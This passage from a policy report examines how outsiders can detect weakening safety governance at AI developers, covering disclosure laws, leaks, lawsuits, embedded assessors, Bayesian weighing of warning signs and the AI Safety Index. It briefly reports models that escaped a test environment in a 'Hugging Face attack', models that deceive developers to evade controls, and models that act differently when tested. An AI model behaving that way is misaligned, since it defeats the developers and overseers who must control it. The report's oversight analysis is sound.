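From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it has received, without naming companies. An outsider might learn how many incidents developers reported in a year, but not how many each company reported.

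SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so under these definitions OpenAI would have to report it only if it met the second test. OpenAI asked California's governor after the attack to strengthen the law with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

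The EU code comes closest to addressing governance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to make particular people responsible for severe risks, including at board level, and to give them enough staff, money and computing power. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026, so its officials can ask how large a safety team is, but the public can't see the answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the law.

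Outsiders learn more from these laws about a company's rules and tests than about who wins its internal arguments. But SB 53 forbids companies from making materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks. If a company wrote that its safety committee reviews every major release when the committee had not met for a year, California could fine it up to $1 million. A fine that size is trivial for these companies, though the investigation might matter to them.

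### Promises to the White House and answers to surveys

The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls.

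The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones that followed. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

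Outsiders can check some of these promises within weeks, though a company could meet the first by renaming an existing team. The board review may reveal more at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, because each will need to choose independent directors of the parent company to examine its AI work. If the companies name those directors, outsiders will know whom to question at the next annual meeting.

The White House task force that oversees the accord has also told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). These reports help officials, but outsiders benefit only if the task force publishes them.

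Surveys sometimes reveal facts that no law requires companies to disclose. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one developer reported that its product safety team had a single full-time employee. Other answers are too brief to be of much use. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a question on whether an organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, and one respondent answered "yes". Companies choose whether to take part, and nobody checks most of what they write.

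### Leaks, lawsuits and government inquiries

Leaks are often the fastest source. The *Financial Times* reported the changes to OpenAI's Preparedness team within weeks, though OpenAI disputed the account. But leaks depend on how many reporters follow a company and whether its employees feel safe talking to them, so a company may look better because its staff are afraid to speak.

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose evidence it would not publish voluntarily. During discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Elon Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024, and the case reached trial in spring 2026.

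| Evidence | When it happened | When it became public in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever's 52-page memo about Sam Altman to the independent directors | Autumn 2023 | November 2025 |
| Mira Murati's account of the model that was to skip the joint safety board | Before she left in September 2024 | May 2026 |
| The value of Altman's stakes in nine companies that dealt with OpenAI | Agreement with Helion in 2024 | May 2026 |
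| Two formal requests by the safety committee for a delay | After the committee gained its powers in September 2024 | Spring 2026 |

Most of this evidence came out one and a half to two and a half years after the events. A regulator who learned in May 2026 that an executive had nearly bypassed a review of a 2024 model could do nothing about that release. Reporters had already published parts of the story, so for some of these facts the case mainly added sworn confirmation and detail.

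Few people could use discovery as Musk did. His donations gave him a basis for suing, and he could afford more than two years of litigation. His lawyers also chose which documents to show. The two requests for a delay are especially useful because they helped OpenAI's side, which shows that evidence from a hostile lawsuit can include signs that governance works. No comparable case has forced Google DeepMind or Meta's AI group to disclose internal documents, so the lack of visible disputes there is not evidence that none occurred.

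Government investigators have similar powers, but they usually keep what they collect to themselves. *OpenAI Report Card* lists several inquiries into the company. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The agency generally keeps such documents confidential while it investigates. The public may learn what they contain only if the commission brings a case or announces a settlement, which can take years.

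Letters from members of Congress appear much sooner, but they often repeat press reports. The House Oversight Committee's letter to Altman and the Democrats' letter about the dismissals both relied on newspapers for important claims, so the letters aren't independent evidence for those claims.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside groups have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this can miss serious problems. A model can do harm while the developer's staff are using it, long before the public can use it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. Apollo Research argued that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind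 the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The groups OpenAI chose in November are well regarded, and each has a different task:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' controls and whether anyone could detect it.
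- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the access it has.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, from early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work.

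Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms for this kind of arrangement. It states that Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its work is safe. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides any requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs.

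Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second limit is serious because the models behind the Hugging Face attack were in a test environment when they escaped, and Transluce might have to leave out a problem at that stage. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report.

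Apollo Research's rule about conversations matters more for governance. If, for example, an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a manager cut a test short to meet a launch date, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence behind the finding.

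Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

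By December, Apollo itself was complaining about its limited access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", which Apollo considered too narrow for a credible embedded assessment.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. An outsider who can read every internal message could also do a lot of damage. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is normal practice for security flaws.

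The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz made the same criticism but welcomed the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to create it. The assessors may still find important faults in models and monitors. They are less likely to discover that an executive ignored a tester, because the evidence is usually in messages and private conversations.

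The programme could be more valuable to the Safety and Security Committee than to the public. The committee appears to have no staff of its own, and Transluce's report will give it findings that management did not write. Transluce can also complain to the committee about its access, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If the first reports list few refusals, or the committee overturns some of them, the current limits will look like caution during a pilot programme. A long list of refusals that nobody reversed would support the critics.

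### When the AI company is part of a larger one

A listed parent company's many filings may contain very little about its AI unit. Securities rules generally require a company to report what is material, or important to a reasonable investor in the whole business. If a parent with $400 billion in yearly revenue cut its AI safety spending from $200 million to $100 million, the saving would equal 0.025% of revenue. The cut could halve the number of people who test for catastrophic risks and still be far too small to appear in the accounts.

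The accounts also combine AI with other work. In their reports for 2025, Alphabet divided its business into Google's services, its cloud business and smaller ventures, and Meta separated its apps from its virtual reality division. Neither reported its main AI research group separately. Google DeepMind's UK subsidiary does file its own accounts. These give the number of employees and staff costs, but don't separate safety staff from the rest, and they appear about nine months after the year ends.

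The same event can therefore look very different from outside. Consider the person who leads safety oversight at each company, and suppose that person resigns after losing an argument over a release:

- At Anthropic, the chair of the board's safety and risk committee is a director, so the company must announce the departure within four business days and describe the dispute if it was the reason.
- At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee is a director of the nonprofit. No securities rule requires an announcement, though the attorneys general might hear of it, and reporters would probably notice when the name vanished from the website.
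- At Google DeepMind and Meta, the leaders of internal safety reviews are employees. Their parents need not report such a resignation at all.
- At SpaceX, a departing director would trigger a filing, but the head of safety at xAI would not.

Anthropic is now the easiest of the five to observe through official filings, and OpenAI probably reveals more through lawsuits, leaks and inquiries.

### What stays out of sight

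The public has no regular way to see a board's minutes. Shareholders can sometimes obtain them, and a court may later release parts. Even then, minutes seldom record how long a discussion lasted or whether a director backed down.

Safety budgets are almost as hard to find. A company may publish one impressive figure, such as the computing power it uses for monitoring, but none of the laws requires it to publish the safety team's budget every year. EU officials could ask for that budget. OpenAI's nonprofit must report its own spending, which does not include the company's.

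Objections that managers overrule leave the fewest traces. A model report can accurately list every test without mentioning that a tester wanted another month of testing. Outsiders usually learn of such objections through a resignation, a leak or testimony, each of which requires a court order or someone willing to take a risk.

Anthropic and its trust could answer many of the open questions, such as who can dissolve the trust, by publishing the trust agreement. This would not reveal anything about how a model works.

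### The channels compared

| Channel | What is shown | Delay | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Voting control, risks and major contracts | Published once, before shares go on sale | Anthropic and SpaceX; OpenAI if it lists |
| Annual proxy statement | Directors, executive pay and deals with insiders | Up to about 16 months | Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta |
| Form 8-K | Directors' departures, bylaw changes and ethics waivers | Four business days | Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta |
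| State charter filings | Purpose, share classes and voting rights | Days, if someone checks | OpenAI, Anthropic and the three listed parents |
| Nonprofit's tax return | Directors, staff numbers, pay and deals with insiders | 11 to 22 months | OpenAI |
| Shareholders' inspection rights | Minutes and board papers, often in confidence | Months, or longer if the company resists | All, but only for shareholders |
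| SB 53 | Safety frameworks and model reports | At release; up to 30 days for framework changes | All |
| RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and a yearly state report | From January 2027 | All |
| EU code of practice | Full reports for officials and some public summaries | Officials receive model reports by release | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI |
| White House accord | Whether companies hire auditors and hold board reviews | First deadlines on 31 December 2026; none for audit results | All |
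| Leaks | Internal disputes, team closures and hurried tests | Days to years | Mostly OpenAI |
| Lawsuits | Sworn testimony and internal documents | Often about two years | Mostly OpenAI |
| Government inquiries | Investigators' questions, and sometimes their findings | Weeks for questions; often years for findings | Mostly OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Embedded assessors | Flaws in models and monitors, and refusals of access | Probably several months | OpenAI; Anthropic has pledged a programme |

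## How much each sign proves, alone and together

Directors leave well-run companies too, so a departure is evidence of hollowing out only if departures are more common at hollowed-out companies. A sign's likelihood ratio is the share of hollowed-out companies that show it divided by the share of sound companies that show it. A sign with a ratio of 1 is useless because it is equally common in both groups.

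### Working out the odds

An observer starts with some opinion of a company, and a sign should change that opinion by a definite amount. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The prior odds express the opinion held before the sign appeared, and the posterior odds the opinion held afterwards.

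In an example with invented figures, 200 of 1,000 AI companies have hollowed-out governance and 800 have sound governance. An observer who knows nothing else about one of them should put the chance that it is hollowed out at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. Then its head of safety leaves, and the post stays empty for six months. This happens at 60% of the hollowed-out companies and 30% of the sound ones, so the sign is twice as likely at a hollowed-out company. That doubles the odds to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. Counting companies gives the same answer. The post is empty at 120 hollowed-out companies and 240 sound ones, so two in three companies with the sign are still sound.

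Next, the company publishes a safety report six weeks late. Late reports occur at 45% of the hollowed-out companies and 15% of the sound ones, a ratio of 3. If the two signs are independent within each group, meaning that an empty post makes a late report no more likely, the odds that the company is hollowed out rise to 1.5 and the probability to 60%.

But perhaps the head of safety used to write the reports, so almost any company would be late after losing that person. Suppose, among companies with an empty post, reports are late at 90% of the hollowed-out ones and 80% of the sound ones. The late report then has a ratio of only about 1.1, and the estimate rises from 33% to 36% instead of to 60%.

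A reader's conclusion depends as much on their starting opinion as on the signs. Together, the two independent signs multiply by six the odds that a company's safety governance is being hollowed out. Someone who started at a 5% probability would move to 24%, and someone who started at 50% would move to 86%. A company's critics and defenders can therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether this is happening.

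Real ratios are probably smaller than those in the example. Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied listed companies, and the increase in bad events they found after a surprise departure implies a ratio of roughly 1.2. A sign that weak would raise an estimate from 20% to 23%. Nobody has measured a ratio for safety governance at AI companies.

### Mistakes in reading the signs

A sign's value as a warning depends on how much more common it is at companies that failed than at companies that turned out well, so researchers have to look for it equally hard in both groups. Enron, Boeing and Theranos all had distinguished directors, but so do many companies that never harm anyone. Boeing had no safety committee, but neither did Airbus.

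Investigators looking back on an accident know which of several hundred thousand pages to read, but beforehand the important warning is mixed in with complaints that came to nothing. Outsiders can avoid being misled by writing down in advance what would worry them, as Not For Private Gain did when it named five signs to watch at OpenAI. They should also write down what would reassure them, because otherwise every later event may seem to confirm the worry.

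Ordinary turnover produces many false alarms. Suppose an observer watches five AI companies for 20 signs, and each sign has a 10% chance of appearing in a given year at a soundly run company. The observer should expect ten signs a year even if all five are soundly run. A company that grows or reorganises quickly will produce more false alarms.

A single dispute can also produce many signs. OpenAI's board crisis in 2023 led to the departure of directors, press investigations, a lawsuit, sworn testimony and several critical websites. Counting these separately mostly means counting the same dispute again. It is safer to group the signs by cause and ask what each group would look like at a sound company. Testimony can still make an old allegation more credible, but it is not evidence of a second event.

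The absence of bad news is good evidence that a company's safety governance is sound only if bad news would have come out. In the example, 40% of the hollowed-out companies and 70% of the sound ones have no empty post. If outsiders could always see an empty post, finding none would lower the estimated chance that a company is hollowed out from 20% to 12.5%. If they learn of only one in ten empty posts, hearing of none lowers it to just 19.5%.

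### Open companies and watched signs

A company that encourages people to report problems will seem to have more problems. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* describes a study of internal hotlines by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, in which companies faced fewer lawsuits when more employees used the hotline, gave more detail and saw management follow up. Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag* reports that the data covered thousands of listed US companies, and that those with more hotline reports also paid less in fines.

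NAVEX Global's *Strength in Numbers* (2018) reports that total settlements were 20.4% lower at companies whose internal hotlines were used more, and links low use to suspect governance. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines and so has an interest in the result. The hotlines may not have caused the difference, since a company with good managers may have both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Either way, someone who avoided the companies with the most internal complaints would probably be avoiding some of the best.

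Openness therefore distorts comparisons between companies. It has less effect on comparisons of one company with its own past, as long as the company's disclosure stays about the same. If a developer stops publishing its testers' objections, that change is itself worth asking about.

Companies also learn which signs outsiders watch. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. If investors check whether an AI company has a safety committee, the company can keep the committee but give it no real work. The committee could meet every quarter to hear a talk on industry trends and see test results only after the launch, while its charter, membership and number of meetings all look fine.

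When hollowed-out companies avoid a sign because outsiders are watching for it, the sign's likelihood ratio falls. Suppose that 40% of hollowed-out companies used to close their safety committees, compared with 10% of sound ones. If closures start to attract attention and only 12% of hollowed-out companies still close their committees, while the rate among sound companies stays the same, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.2. The remaining committees also become less reassuring, because more of them exist in name only.

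Some signs are hard to fake because the company has to give something up. It loses revenue when it holds back a finished product, and it loses control over the news when it lets an outside group publish an unwelcome finding. Questions about results are also harder to prepare for than questions about structure. For example, a shareholder could ask what the safety committee changed during the year and compare the answer with the release dates.

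### What employee reviews predicted

Researchers have tested some public signs on ordinary companies. *Tone at the Bottom* (Campbell and Shang, 2021) tested whether anonymous reviews on Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers, could predict misconduct. The study used reviews of more than 4,000 listed companies from 2008 to 2016, with a vocabulary of over 11,500 words, according to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*.

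The researchers looked for words that appeared more often in reviews of companies that later broke the law than in reviews of similar companies that didn't. They combined these words into an index and tested it on cases they had not used to build it. The words were often indirect signs of lawbreaking. Good Jobs First, whose violations database the researchers used, quotes examples from the *Wall Street Journal* that include "favoritism" and "hostile" but also "compliance" and "meritocracy".

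The index rose before violations and fell while regulators were enforcing the law. It improved predictions even after Campbell and Shang accounted for a company's size, performance, industry, press coverage, past violations and average Glassdoor rating. It worked best for longer-term risk and at companies with little history of misconduct, and it also predicted whistleblower complaints.

Campbell and Shang's summary reports these gains without a hit rate, and an index can improve predictions and still be wrong about most of the companies it flags. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 companies are about to commit a serious violation, and an index flags 30 of them along with 190 innocent companies. A regulator with limited staff would find that list useful, but about six in seven companies on it would have done nothing wrong.

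Employees' star ratings also give some warning. *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* reports that overall ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations while financial misconduct was under way. The fall was concentrated among older employees, those in the headquarters' home state and those more likely to be managers, who presumably knew more. Makridis and Zhou, in *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, measured a larger fall of 0.32 standard deviations after the misconduct became public. Much of the drop that outsiders notice therefore comes after the misconduct is already known.

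These methods do not transfer directly to AI companies. Campbell and Shang needed thousands of companies and many violations to learn which words mattered. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and none has yet caused the kind of catastrophe their safety frameworks describe. Most of the violations in the data were ordinary breaches of the law. Most employee reviews of a large AI developer would describe sales targets and office politics, and few would come from its safety team.

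Employees with the most to report may be the least free to post reviews. *Employer Reputation and the Labor Market* (2023) notes that Glassdoor probably has too few reviews, partly because non-disclosure agreements bind some employees. It also notes that five-star ratings became more common over the period it covers. OpenAI's exit agreements once gave departing staff a strong financial reason to keep quiet. A company can also ask contented employees to write reviews, which is why Wadds is suspicious of any perfect score.

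The finding that the employees closest to the decisions know the most probably applies to AI companies too. An AI company's board could make better use of this than the public can, by surveying safety staff anonymously every six months and comparing the answers over time. A similar survey at Boeing in 2016 produced alarming results well before the first 737 MAX crash.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (latest edition July 2026) is the best-known attempt to combine many signs into one grade. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts read the same evidence, collected up to 3 June, and graded each company in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades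 to get each company's overall grade.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D | F | F | D |

The overall grade is a poor measure of hollowing out, because governance and accountability make up only a sixth of it. Three of the four indicators in that area concern whistleblowing, and only one concerns the company's structure. If Anthropic's grade in that area fell from B to F, its overall score would drop from 2.66 to 2.16, and it would still rank above Google DeepMind.

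A company's overall safety score can rise while its governance grade falls. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.64 overall and A- for governance. A year later the overall score was slightly higher, but the governance grade had fallen to B. The panel and the indicators had changed a little, and the experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from Anthropic's conduct.

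The Index's most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The finding is strong evidence that voluntary pledges are weak under competition, but much weaker evidence about any one of the four companies, because a sign that nearly every leading developer shows does little to distinguish them. xAI, which got an F overall, is not among the four, but it had made fewer promises.

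The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, and xAI, for the first time, did not. The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of information on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

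Disclosure can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it said that testers finished only after staff had used the model widely for some time. The Index now recommends that OpenAI test for internal risks earlier. The recommendation is sensible, but companies that said nothing about this avoided the criticism. The problem may grow, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that leading developers are disclosing less.

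Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This is a fair reason to question how harsh the grades are, but a strict panel can still rank companies correctly if it grades them all by the same standard. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises developers who let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. That objection has some force against indicators about hosted products, but less against checking whether a company has a safety framework at all.

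An index can also reward paperwork. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, objected to an older transparency index because GPT-4 earned half the points for methods and basic facts, although OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built the model. The AI Safety Index is less exposed to this problem because its experts use judgement and consider what companies have done. Reviewers found that the treatment of whistleblowers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match the written policy. Still, answering the institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the institute suggests ways on its website for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort".

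Agreement between indexes is weaker evidence when they share sources. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that separate ratings by the research group SaferAI also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. But the institute's 2026 Index uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence, so the two ratings are not fully independent. The most useful part of the Index for detecting hollowing out is the file of evidence behind the grades, because readers can use it to follow one company on one subject across editions.

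### The catalogue of signs

The weights in this table are judgements. Low means a likelihood ratio of up to about 1.5, medium means 1.5 to 4, and high means more than 4. Each weight applies to the ordinary form of a sign, and the strong form deserves more weight. In the rows marked "Recovery", the weight is for the sign as evidence that governance has improved, and the other explanation is less flattering to the company.

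| Sign | What it suggests | Other explanation | Strong form | Weight and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent director leaves | The director expects trouble or has lost an argument | Age, workload or a new job | Several directors who voted together leave and describe the dispute | Low: routine at sound companies |
| A new director has less safety expertise or has business ties | Management wanted an easier colleague | The board needed financial skills | A large customer's chief executive replaces a safety specialist whom the board overruled | Medium: the board loses knowledge for years |
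| No board committee has written responsibility for safety | Warnings may stop at management | The full board handles safety itself | The board also has no regular reports on safety, and regulators have recently fined the company | Low: some sound companies lack one too |
| A safety team closes or disperses | Nobody combines findings or objects to launches | Safety staff work better beside model builders | Its budget and access to the board disappear as well | Medium: the cost depends on who takes over the work |
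| A senior safety post stays empty | Leaders can do without an objector | Good candidates are scarce | It stays empty for a year while the company releases major models | Medium: outsiders can date it, and the excuse weakens with time |
| Safety staff resign | They have lost influence | Rivals are recruiting, or the whole company has high turnover | They leave faster than colleagues, give up money and name a specific decision | Low: few counts allow for normal turnover |
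| A safety report appears late | The company released the model before finishing its tests | Writing took longer than testing | The company's most capable model is the first to have a late report | Medium: both dates are public, but the cause seldom is |
| Management overrules a tester without a written answer | Testers can't stop a launch | Someone answered in a conversation | The board never hears of the objection | High: it directly shows a loss of power, though outsiders rarely see it |
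| A company weakens its safety framework | The rule had become inconvenient | Experience showed that the rule was badly designed | The change comes days before a model would break the rule, with no substitute | Low: most leading developers have done it |
| The board grants one executive repeated waivers | Exceptions have become routine | Each exception is narrow and temporary | Nobody checks the results of the earlier waivers | High: rare at sound companies |
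| Founders hold extra votes | Nobody can overrule them | They want protection from short-term investors | One person can dismiss the whole board | Low: common among technology companies |
| A charter change takes power from a safety body | Management wants fewer limits | The body itself needed a check | The body can no longer replace a majority of directors | High: the text shows who lost the power |
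| The company dismisses someone who objected | It punishes dissent | The person broke a serious rule | Colleagues who broke the same rule without objecting keep their jobs | Medium: the decisive facts are usually secret |
| Exit agreements forbid criticism | The company fears what staff know | Standard terms in return for severance pay | The terms are secret and threaten pay already earned | Medium: they also make silence uninformative |
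| Outside assessors get little access | There is something to hide | Security, or the limits of a first trial | The company refuses repeated requests and nobody reverses the refusals | Low: no normal standard exists yet |
| The company discloses almost nothing | Outsiders would dislike the facts | The law requires little of a private company or a unit of a larger one | It stops publishing something it used to publish | Low: silence fits good and bad governance |
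| Recovery: a safety specialist joins the board | Directors want informed objections | Public relations | The specialist can vote and sometimes changes a decision | Low: one appointment is cheap |
| Recovery: safety staff regain a separate budget and a route to the board | Testers can object again | The change exists only on paper | Staff confirm it anonymously a year later | Medium: costly, but hard to verify |
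| Recovery: the company holds back a finished product | Safety can outweigh revenue | It lacked chips, or the product was poor | A tester asked for the delay before any accident, and the company says what it fixed | Medium: expensive to fake, but motives are mixed |
| Recovery: internal reports of problems increase | Staff trust the reporting channel | There are more problems | Reports rise, and so does the share that managers resolve | Medium: heavy use goes with fewer lawsuits at ordinary companies |
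| Recovery: assessors publish findings that the company disputes | Outsiders can check management | The company chose a harmless subject | The findings concern a model awaiting release and lead to a delay | High: a company with much to hide would rarely allow it |
| Recovery: a safety body regains a power in binding text | The company accepts a limit again | A regulator forced the change | The body then uses the power against management's wishes | High: management can't easily reverse it alone |
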